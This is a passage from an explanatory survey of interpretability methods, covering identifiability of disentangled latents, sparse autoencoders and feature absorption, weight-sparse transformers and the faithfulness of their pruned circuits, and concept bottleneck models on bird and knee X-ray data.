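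In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained a β-VAE with β = 4 on dSprites from three seeds. Its DCI disentanglement score ranged from 0.157 to 0.471, compared with an average of 0.100 for a plain VAE. On 3D Shapes, the same method's score varied little, with an average of 0.805 and a standard deviation of 0.011, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the dataset.

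Seed variation alone may explain a dip in another of Roy and colleagues' results. With a single seed, the dSprites score was 0.471 at β = 4, 0.384 at β = 8 and 0.573 at β = 16. They attribute the dip at β = 8 to a conflict between dropping latents and keeping them. But the dip is only 0.087, while the scores from three seeds at β = 4 differ by as much as 0.314.

### Extra data that rules out the rotation

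One can do better by training on more than separate images, or by assuming more about how the latents produce the images. The aim is identifiability, which means that the data and assumptions together determine the latents, up to harmless changes such as reordering. In the beak example, each kind of extra data rules out the rotated latents u and v.

An auxiliary variable is something people record alongside each image, such as where the photographer took it. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes such variables as the breakthrough that made nonlinear ICA identifiable. The best-known method that uses them, iVAE (Khemakhem et al., 2020), assumes that the latents are independent within each place and that their distributions differ from place to place.

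Suppose redness has variance 4 and hookedness variance 1 in forest photographs. The covariance of u and v is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the rotated latents are dependent. A network could avoid this by halving r before the rotation, which makes both variances 1. But if the variances are swapped in wetland photographs, halving r makes them 0.25 and 4, and the covariance is 1.875. No single rescaling makes the rotated latents independent in both places.

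The iVAE theorem requires 2n + 1 sufficiently different settings for n Gaussian latents whose means and variances both change, or 21 settings for ten latents. The latents can then be recovered up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one.

Class labels can play the same role, and the bird classifier already has them. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, for any two classes, the concepts unique to one of them can be separated from the rest. The proof doesn't assume a Gaussian or any other family of distributions. If the classes are diverse enough, the guarantee extends to every concept that depends on the class. Concepts that don't depend on the class, which might include "in flight" for many species, need an additional sparsity condition.

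Training on pairs of images requires no labels, not even for which factor changed, but someone has to find pairs in which most factors stay fixed, perhaps neighbouring frames of a video. If two photographs differ only in beak colour, r changes between them and h stays the same, whereas u and v both change. Training the model to change few latents within a pair therefore favours r and h over u and v. Locatello and others developed this idea for VAEs in 2020. If two factors always change together, the pairs can identify them only as a block. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) works within a limit of this kind and aims to recover the subspace that several views of the same data share, without identifying each factor in it.

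Another possibility is to assume that the mechanisms are sparse. In a video, each latent may depend on only a few latents from the previous moment, or an action may affect only one or two of them. Rotation makes these dependencies denser, since an action that changed only r now changes both u and v. Lachapelle and colleagues proved in 2022 that favouring sparse dependencies can recover the true latents, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) cites this as an example of sparsity reducing the ambiguity of nonlinear ICA. The method needs sequences or recorded actions, and it separates two latents only if their dependency patterns differ.

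In 2023 Lachapelle and colleagues applied similar reasoning to labels for many tasks. A linear predictor for a task that depends only on beak colour needs one weight if r is a latent, but two if the latents are the rotated u and v, because r = (u − v)/√2. If enough tasks depend on different small groups of factors, the latents that allow the sparsest linear predictors are the true ones, up to reordering and rescaling. This method needs labels for many tasks, but not for the factors themselves.

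An ornithologist may care about only five properties of birds and have no use for a theorem that recovers every property. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) therefore aims to identify only chosen concepts. It requires a general dataset and another dataset for each chosen value of a concept, such as photographs of birds with red beaks, selected with some errors. It treats a concept as one or more directions among the latents, and each extra dataset as the general one reweighted towards the chosen value. The other latents can stay entangled. However, someone has to choose the concepts and collect the examples, so this is close to training on concept labels.

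### Assumptions about the decoder

Some theorems avoid the need for extra data by restricting how latents may affect an image. The main assumption in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) is that different latents have perpendicular effects on the output. This removes every ambiguity except a single rotation or reflection shared by all images. If at most one latent is Gaussian, that ambiguity also disappears, as in linear ICA.

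Rolínek and colleagues found that VAEs tend towards a condition close to this one by accident. But a standard VAE assumes that every latent is Gaussian, and the theorem excludes that case.

Some photographs would break the assumption that factors have perpendicular effects. Two effects are perpendicular if the changes they make to each pixel, multiplied together and then added up over all the pixels, give zero. Beak colour and sky colour satisfy this because they change different pixels. Cloud cover and time of day both darken the whole photograph, so the sum for them is far from zero.

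*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives a guarantee with an explicit error bound, which is more useful for real networks because they rarely meet any assumption exactly. It shows that if a model reconstructs its inputs perfectly, its latents are close to the true ones up to rigid motions such as rotations. Rescaling the latents to be uncorrelated with equal variance and then running linear ICA resolves the rotation. The error depends partly on how sharply the decoder's output can change. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) covers concepts arranged in levels, such as "beak colour" below "beak". It relies on causal minimality, roughly a preference for the simplest causal explanation, and proves that each recovered concept is equivalent to one true latent.

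ICA and its nonlinear variants also assume that the decoder is invertible, meaning that each image comes from only one set of latent values. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) argues that this is the wrong model for some data, such as data whose underlying shape contains loops. Even dSprites breaks the assumption, because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn and no encoder could recover its angle from the image.

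### Tests where the true factors are known

Ordinary photographs come with no full list of true factors, so in *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 realistic rendered images, plus videos, for which they know every factor. They found that existing methods are still hard to apply in practice, particularly to complex images.

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. The five true factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, all of which the experimenters control. An ordinary network trained with labels can reliably predict all five from the images, so the images contain enough information to recover them.

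Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, which learn from experimental changes to single factors, from several views, and from sequences over time. None recovered the factors consistently. The method that learns from changes to single factors received 60,000 images that fit its assumptions about the factors, but it reached a mean correlation coefficient of only 0.285, where 1 would mean that every factor had its own latent. On simulated images of the same tunnel, it reached 0.891. They attribute the drop to noise, because the method assumes that the same settings always produce exactly the same image, which isn't true of a real camera. The method that learns from several views failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one of its views was a sensor reading that almost perfectly matched one of those angles.

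This is strong evidence against those methods, since a simple tunnel should be easier for them than a photograph of a bird. It is weaker evidence about identifiability theory as a whole, because the experimenters set how the factors relate to each other, so the test covers only assumptions about how factors turn into images. The test also predates the 2026 theorems.

Results for paired data were more encouraging in a study of language models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and tried to recover these concepts from the activations of two models. They compared several sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their input from a few active latents in a large set. One variant learns from the differences between the activations for two sentences whose concepts differ, and a theorem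 guarantees that it can identify those changes. As the theory predicts, its scores held steady even when two concepts were completely correlated in the training data. However, the sentences were artificial, and the scores were still far from perfect.

Identifying a latent also doesn't give it a name. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of principal component analysis, whose factors are well defined but often have no clear meaning. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) names latents in a separate step that matches each one to a human concept and fits one regression per concept to translate between their scales. This step needs concept labels, though perhaps not many. When people already know which concepts they want, it may be better to start with labels. In experiments by Mueller and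 colleagues, simple classifiers trained on the concept labels beat every sparse autoencoder until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9.

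## Sparsity in activations and in weights

A test of sparsity can sometimes distinguish beak redness r and hookedness h from their rotated mixtures u and v, even though a test of independence can't. A set of numbers is sparse when most of them are zero. If a bird's beak is red but not hooked, only r is nonzero, while u and v are both nonzero. Rewarding zeros during training may therefore lead a network to learn r and h without labels or paired images.

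### Sparse coding

The idea goes back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*. They trained a model to rebuild each small patch of a photograph from only a few patterns. The patterns it learned were short edges at various positions and angles, much like those that excite simple cells in the visual cortex.

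Sparse coding approximates an input x by Dz. Each column of the matrix D, called the dictionary, is a pattern, and z lists how much of each pattern to add. Training looks for the dictionary, and for a z for each input, that minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The L1 norm, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values in z. The dictionary usually has more patterns than x has numbers, so many different z could reconstruct x equally well. Among these, the penalty makes the loss lowest for the z with the smallest L1 norm.

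A bird with only a red beak has (r, h) = (1, 0), which has an L1 norm of 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), which has an L1 norm of 1.41. The vector's ordinary length is 1 in both cases. A Gaussian prior depends only on length, so it gives both the same density, but the L1 penalty is lower with the original axes.

A bird with a red, hooked beak has the opposite effect. Its values are (1, 1) on the original axes, which gives an L1 norm of 2, and (1.41, 0) on the rotated axes, which gives a norm of 1.41. The original axes have the lower average penalty only if photographs that show both properties are less than about 71% as common as photographs that show exactly one. For two independent, equally common properties, this holds if each appears in fewer than 59% of photographs.

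Correlated properties can easily break this condition. In the earlier example of hooked beaks and strong talons, 45% of photographs show both and only 10% show exactly one. The average L1 norm is then 1.00 on the original axes and 0.78 on the rotated ones, so the penalty is lower for the mixtures. Sparsity also doesn't help with the standard Gaussian latents of the rotation argument, because the rotated latents have the same distribution and therefore the same average norm. It helps only when the properties themselves are often absent.

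### L1, L0 and TopK

The most direct measure of sparsity is the L0 norm, the number of nonzero values. Gradient descent can't minimise it directly, because a small change such as lowering a latent from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The L1 norm has a useful gradient, which pushes every active latent towards zero with constant force.

That force also acts on latents needed to reconstruct the input. Suppose a single latent accounts for part of the input, with strength s. The loss for that part is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. At λ = 0.4, every active latent comes out 0.2 too small. This effect is called shrinkage. A feature with s = 1 loses a fifth of its value, and a weak one may lose most of it. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) cites this suppression of weaker features as a drawback of early sparse autoencoders.

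TopK directly fixes the number of active latents by keeping the k largest and setting the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the latents it keeps don't shrink. The table shows what each rule does to three latents whose correct values are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.15.

| Rule | 1.0 becomes | 0.3 becomes | 0.15 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| L0, cost of 0.04 per active latent | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
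| TopK, k = 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The drawback of TopK is that it keeps the same number of activations for an image of a bird against a clear sky as for one of a crowded bird feeder. BatchTopK instead fixes the total across a batch of inputs, so that complicated ones can use more. *Beyond the Hard Budget* keeps the TopK rule but adds a sparsity penalty to the scores before the rule picks the largest.

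TopK also makes latents compete: a latent with a positive score is set to zero if k others score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A "red beak" latent could therefore fire for a cardinal on a bare branch but not for the same cardinal among flowers.

Both approaches can leave some latents permanently unused. With an L1 penalty, the encoder usually ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero. When a latent's score is negative, or is not among the k largest under TopK, the latent receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. A latent that is inactive on every input is called dead, because the reconstruction error can't make it active again. Researchers reset dead latents during training or train them on a separate objective, such as reconstructing what the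 active latents missed.

Rescaling can also lower an L1 penalty substantially without any real gain in sparsity, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. For example, halving every latent and doubling every dictionary column halves the penalty but leaves Dz and the number of active latents unchanged. The usual fix is to hold each dictionary column at length 1.

### The sparse autoencoder

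A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies sparse coding to the activations inside a network instead of to pixels. Ordinary sparse coding has to search for the best z for every new input. An SAE learns an encoder that computes z in one step. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. For an activation vector a,

z = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ) and â = W_d z + b_d

and training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Here Wₑ and W_d are weight matrices, bₑ and b_d are constants added to each score and each output, and the columns of W_d are the dictionary. For the bird classifier, a would be the encoder's 512 numbers, and z might have 8,000 latents with a few dozen active on any photograph. If the 512 numbers hold more features than they have room for (superposition), the extra latents could give each feature its own. Someone then names each latent from the photographs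 that activate it most.

Most SAEs describe a network whose weights are frozen, and they may miss what matters to its answer because squared error weighs each direction by its size, not by its effect on the answer. If the background shifts the activations by 10 units and a red beak shifts them by 1, leaving out the background adds 100 to the squared error and leaving out the beak adds only 1, even if the last layer relies on the beak to identify the species. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore lists a second test alongside reconstruction error, in which researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the network and measure how much of its performance remains.

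In 2024 Braun and colleagues made that test the training objective. They trained SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the network's original output and its output when it runs on the rebuilt activations. This makes the SAE keep what affects the output, including small directions such as the one for the beak. It doesn't guarantee that the network computes the output in the same way, since different intermediate values can give the same output.

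With either objective, the SAE is an add-on that leaves the original network's computation unchanged. Changing the features that the network itself uses requires building sparsity into its training, as the *Sparse Transformer* described earlier does for language. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. It claims to produce interpretable features without losing performance, and argues that SAEs added after training often reduce accuracy and damage the shared structure of images and text. This is evidence that interpretability does not have to reduce performance, though the paper makes that wider claim conditional on the result holding for other architectures.

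*Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (2022) used sparse coding to design the layers of an image classifier, which matched the accuracy of standard convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It gave only preliminary evidence that these layers were easier to interpret. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) kept the trained encoder and made only the last layer sparse, which slightly reduced performance. A person then has far fewer latents to examine for each species, but the latents don't change, so any that were polysemantic remain so.

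### Splitting, absorption and concepts that no latent can match

When researchers give an SAE more latents, a general latent often splits into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for "bird of prey" in a small dictionary might become separate latents for hawks, owls and eagles in a larger one. Because the features found depend on the size of the dictionary, there is no single correct list of them. Training with a different seed also changes the list.

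Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "red beak" and "cardinal" are perpendicular directions in the activations, each of length 1, and every cardinal in the data has a red beak. The accurate code for a cardinal has both latents at 1, for an L1 norm of 2. The SAE could instead learn a "cardinal" latent whose dictionary column points halfway between the two directions. At a value of 1.41, that latent alone rebuilds the activations perfectly, with one fewer active latent and a lower L1 norm, so the L0, L1 and TopK criteria all favour it. The encoder only has to subtract the cardinal score from the red-beak score, so that "red beak" fires for other red-beaked birds and stays at zero for cardinals.

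*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines absorption as the failure of a general feature to fire after a more specific one has taken over its direction. The usual way of naming latents, by looking at the inputs that activate them, doesn't reveal absorption. Every photograph that activates the "red beak" latent shows a red beak, so the name looks right. To find the photographs the latent misses, someone has to collect pictures of red-beaked birds independently and check whether it fires for all of them.

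Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) treat the conflict more generally in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that forcing each latent to have one meaning makes an SAE use its latents less efficiently and reconstruct its input less accurately. How polysemantic the best SAE is depends on the data, mainly on how often features occur together. The beak-and-talon arithmetic shows the same dependence on a small scale. If their assumptions hold for real activations, even an SAE that minimises its loss perfectly would have polysemantic latents, so better optimisation alone won't remove them.

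Geometry also limits which concepts a latent can match. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of its examples and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A ReLU latent activates on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all other inputs.

Suppose a single activation measures body size, with small birds at 1, medium ones at 2 and large ones at 3. One latent can pick out large birds by firing above 2.5, but no single latent can pick out medium birds, because any threshold that includes them also includes small or large birds. Two latents can pick them out together if one fires above 1.5 and the other below 2.5, since only medium birds activate both. No such combination can pick out "unusually sized" birds, meaning small or large but not medium, because any range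 that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general versions of these statements. They show which concepts some choice of weights could represent, not which ones an SAE will learn, so a trained SAE may do worse. Combinations also allow many more concepts, since 1,000 latents have 1,000 single activation sets but 499,500 pairs. To use those concepts, a reader has to know which latents to read together.

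They also point out that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. The set of inputs that activate a neuron is always a concept in their sense, even if no one has a word for it. That fits Cammarata's V-shape neuron, but a well-defined set of activating photographs may still include, for every property on an ornithologist's list, some birds that have it and some that don't.

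### Splitting neurons in vision networks without changing the output

Another way to deal with polysemantic neurons is to split each one into separate neurons. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) did this in ResNet-50, the image classifier with the lipstick-and-boar neuron. Its channel 1660 (a channel is a neuron repeated at every position in the image) responded strongly to parts of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They replaced it with two channels, one responding much more strongly to clocks and the other to cauliflowers.

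In *DUNE* (2026), previously titled *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, Bağci, Schiele and colleagues extend this approach to large vision models and remove the need for class labels. They object that SAEs replace a network's activations with an approximation, which alters its behaviour. Their method instead splits a unit's activation into parts that add up to the original. If a unit with activation 0.9 becomes sub-units with activations 0.7 and 0.2, and both keep the original outgoing weight w, the next layer receives 0.7w + 0.2w = 0.9w, as before. The network's outputs are therefore identical, and its accuracy can't fall.

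The lack of a trade-off therefore applies to accuracy, not to how clean the sub-units are. *DUNE* claims that they are more coherent in meaning than the original units and that repeated runs give similar splits, which needs separate evidence. The classifier's reasoning is also unchanged, so if its next layer treated clock-like and cauliflower-like patterns as interchangeable, it still does. But a person can now see which pattern was present and switch one off without the other.

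### Training with almost all weights at zero

Readable activations may still be connected in ways people can't follow. Explaining an answer requires finding the circuit, the set of components and connections that computes it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that some circuits built from SAE latents in language models had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the connections themselves sparse by training language models in which nearly all weights are zero.

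Gao and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The number of nonzero weights allowed fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still received gradient updates, so it could become nonzero again. They constrained activations less, keeping the largest quarter at each location. They also tried a smooth approximation to the L0 norm in place of the hard cut-off, but it gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

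Sparse weights should make the model less likely to rotate its features, since reading r from u and v takes two weights instead of one. When few weights are available, spreading a concept over several channels leaves fewer connections for the model's other computations.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model by learning an on/off switch for every node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation). They trained the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Except when studying other loss targets, they looked for the smallest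 circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the correct answer.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. The text in the code opens with a bracket and a quotation mark, which together form one token. In the earliest layer, one neuron becomes positive for this token whichever kind of mark it contains. A second neuron becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
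2. Ten layers further on, an attention head moves information between tokens. Such a head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" from the tokens that match. Here the key comes from the neuron that detects any quotation mark, and the value comes from the neuron that tells the two kinds apart.
3. The query at the last token is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, and the model outputs a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

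The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses, so someone could plausibly have found it by following the weights, without starting from a task. The paper's other circuits are less isolated. One determines how many brackets should close a list, and its 6 channels have 283 connections.

The bracket circuit gave Gao and colleagues a testable prediction. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long enough list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model does close long nested lists incorrectly, and so do dense models of similar ability, whose weights are almost all nonzero. So the circuit explains some of the unpruned model's behavior, at least on this task.

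### Smaller circuits and their price

Averaged over the 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged performance on that circuit's task, so by these tests the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

For a model of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because there are more positions where those weights can go. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the models they trained, complex tasks involved some polysemantic nodes.

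The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and when the nonzero weights are scattered, most of that computation is wasted on zeros. Gao and colleagues expect this inefficiency to be permanent and conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

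They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model using a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and neuron layer. Part of the loss measures how accurately each bridge translates. The rest measures how closely the predictions match the dense model's when a run starts in one model and crosses a bridge into the other.

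In one experiment, researchers gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" channel to the value for a single mark. When they used a bridge to apply that change to the dense model, its probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. The experiments covered only two hand-picked nodes in four-layer models, so they show that a bridge can transfer a concept between models but not how often it does.

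### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one that the full model uses. In February 2026, a researcher replicated the work by training sparse and dense models on simple English stories. The results largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was less consistent on one of the three tasks. The researcher also found several ways in which pruning was misleading.

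One test compared an ordinary task with a nonsense version of it. In the ordinary task, the model had to follow a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which a competent language model wouldn't predict. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, so the method can assemble a circuit for behaviour that the model doesn't have. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, which suggests that circuit size gives some information about whether the behaviour is real.

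Parts of the model also changed roles after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token and worked only because the values it copied were close to zero except at names. Another node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.

A third test tried circuits on new inputs. The researcher pruned a model 100 times on sentences that mentioned one man and one woman, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the person named first. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender, but this rule fails when both people have the same gender. Many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss failed in this way. The full model chose correctly for 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying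 on that rule.

One cause is the normalisation step between layers, which rescales activations to a standard size. Deleting most nodes makes the activations smaller, so normalisation magnifies the remaining nodes' contributions. When the researcher froze the scales at their values in the full model, the circuits needed to reach the same accuracy were much larger. Deletion can also remove components whose effects cancel each other, and a search over thousands of choices about which nodes to keep will find such combinations.

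These results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training. Most of the tests also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values (mean ablation). Zeroing gave smaller circuits but, as the researcher later acknowledged, perhaps less faithful ones. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, which requires that any supposedly irrelevant node can be given its value from some other input without changing the model's behavior.

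Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, guarded against these problems in a study of image classifiers. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and normalisation could not magnify the surviving nodes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained vision transformers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. The weights became more modular, dividing more cleanly into groups with strong internal connections. But at equal fidelity to their models, the circuits for individual classes were slightly larger than in the original network, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. The original circuits already contained 15% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000, far too many for a person to follow.

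That is consistent with the 16-fold reduction, because removing weights from a finished network is different from training with the constraint throughout. But it shows that zeros in the weight matrices aren't enough to make a computation simple. Without the limit on normalisation, the circuits of pruned models would have looked smaller than they were, so the same check is worth applying to the language models.

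Comparisons between sparse and dense circuits also depend on the method used. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero to predict the next step of short logical proofs. The two models seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule chose the ten highest-scoring heads in each. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. Overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance. These results make it less likely that a sparse model's circuits reveal how a dense model does the same task, at least for models trained without bridges.

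### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights instead of circuits. They asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters across text like the model's whole training data, rather than on one task.

They set a weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate conditions as short pieces of code, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a condition, they restored the weight only where the condition held, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the condition holds leaves a rise of 1, the condition recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 8, those other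 places account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A condition that held at more than half of all positions failed automatically, because a condition that always held would otherwise recover the whole effect.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the condition and the percentage that passed reliably across ten new samples. The story models are a sparse and dense pair from the February replication, and Pythia-70m is a small dense language model.

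| Model | Same text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The advantage of sparse models grew under the stricter test, which is good evidence that sparse training changes the weights and doesn't just suit a particular pruning method. Among the weights whose removal most affected the loss, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. The ranking of the four models stayed the same when different language models wrote the conditions, but the percentages changed by up to about 30 points, so the ranking is much more reliable than the absolute figures.

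By the strict test, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the weights that are exactly zero, which need no interpretation, when they say that the great majority of parameters have an explanation. However, their conditions could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that mattered whenever a sentence concerned a person would have failed the test, however simple its role.

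Passing the test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, but its nine incoming weights matter under separate conditions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A unit with a single good name can therefore combine several narrower detectors.

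## Concept bottlenecks trained on labelled concepts

With disentanglement and sparsity penalties, people name the learned concepts only after training. For a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people first choose the concepts and label the training photographs with them, and training then ties one unit to each concept. The labels remove the ambiguity between beak redness r and the mixture u, because a unit that tracked u would also respond to hooked beaks and so get many "red beak" labels wrong.

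### The two stages and their loss

A CBM computes its answer in two stages:

ĉ = f(x) and p = g(ĉ)

The encoder f turns the photograph x into a list of concept scores ĉ, usually probabilities between 0 and 1. The label predictor g turns those scores into the species probabilities p. The scores form a bottleneck between the image and the answer because g receives nothing else. In many models g is a single linear layer, so a person can look up how much the "red beak" score contributes to the score for "northern cardinal".

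Each training example consists of an image, its species and a yes or no for every concept. The loss is

L = L_y + λ Σ L_c

Here L_y is the ordinary species loss, and the sum runs over the concepts. For a yes-or-no concept, L_c is also the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The concept term acts as a regulariser with weight λ. It compares each unit with human judgements, unlike a penalty on dependence or on nonzero activations, which doesn't involve names.

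Researchers used this approach for faces and animals in 2009, before it had its current name, but end-to-end networks later overtook it in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a method for converting an existing network, which resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds the concept loss to that layer. The trained model predicts the concepts itself, so new images don't need concept labels.

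Labelling the training images is expensive. CUB, the bird dataset that most of this research uses, has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, so labelling every attribute in every photograph takes about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites this cost as the reason that supervised concept learning scales poorly. Some newer methods use language models to supply the labels.

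### Independent, sequential and joint training

There are three common ways to train the two parts.

| Regime | What the label predictor g learns from | Does the species loss change the encoder f? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | No |
| Sequential | Scores from the finished encoder | No |
| Joint | Scores from the encoder as it trains | Yes |

With independent training, g learns from concept labels of 0 or 1 but receives estimated probabilities at test time, a mismatch that *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes. Suppose the encoder's score for red beaks averages only 0.6, and a red beak should raise the cardinal score by 3. An independently trained g learns a weight of 3, so at test time a red beak raises the cardinal score by only 1.8 on average. A sequentially trained g can learn a weight of 5, which produces the correct increase of 3 when the encoder's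 score is 0.6. But if a person corrects the red-beak score to 1, the red beak raises the cardinal score by 5, which overstates the evidence. Sequential training therefore tends to give better answers when nobody intervenes, while independent training tends to benefit more from corrections.

Joint training lets the species loss adjust the encoder too. This usually gives the most accurate species predictions, but the scores may represent the intended concepts less accurately. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using a network that computes each concept score from a 33×33-pixel patch of the image. Adding the species loss raised accuracy from 43% to 55% for a simple species classifier fitted to the scores, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

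The size of the drift depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training on species alone. When λ is very large, the concept loss almost completely determines the encoder, and the result approaches sequential training.

### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested all three regimes on two tasks. For birds, they reduced CUB's 312 attributes to 112 and replaced the labels for individual photographs with a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of crows were labelled "black wings", every photograph of a crow got that label. For knees, they used 36,369 X-ray records to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were signs that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

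The knee columns below give the root mean squared error, in grades for severity and in standard deviations for the concepts. An ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from a linear probe, a simple model fitted afterwards to predict the concepts from the network's activations.

| Training | Birds: species error | Birds: concept error | Knees: severity error | Knees: concept error |
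|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

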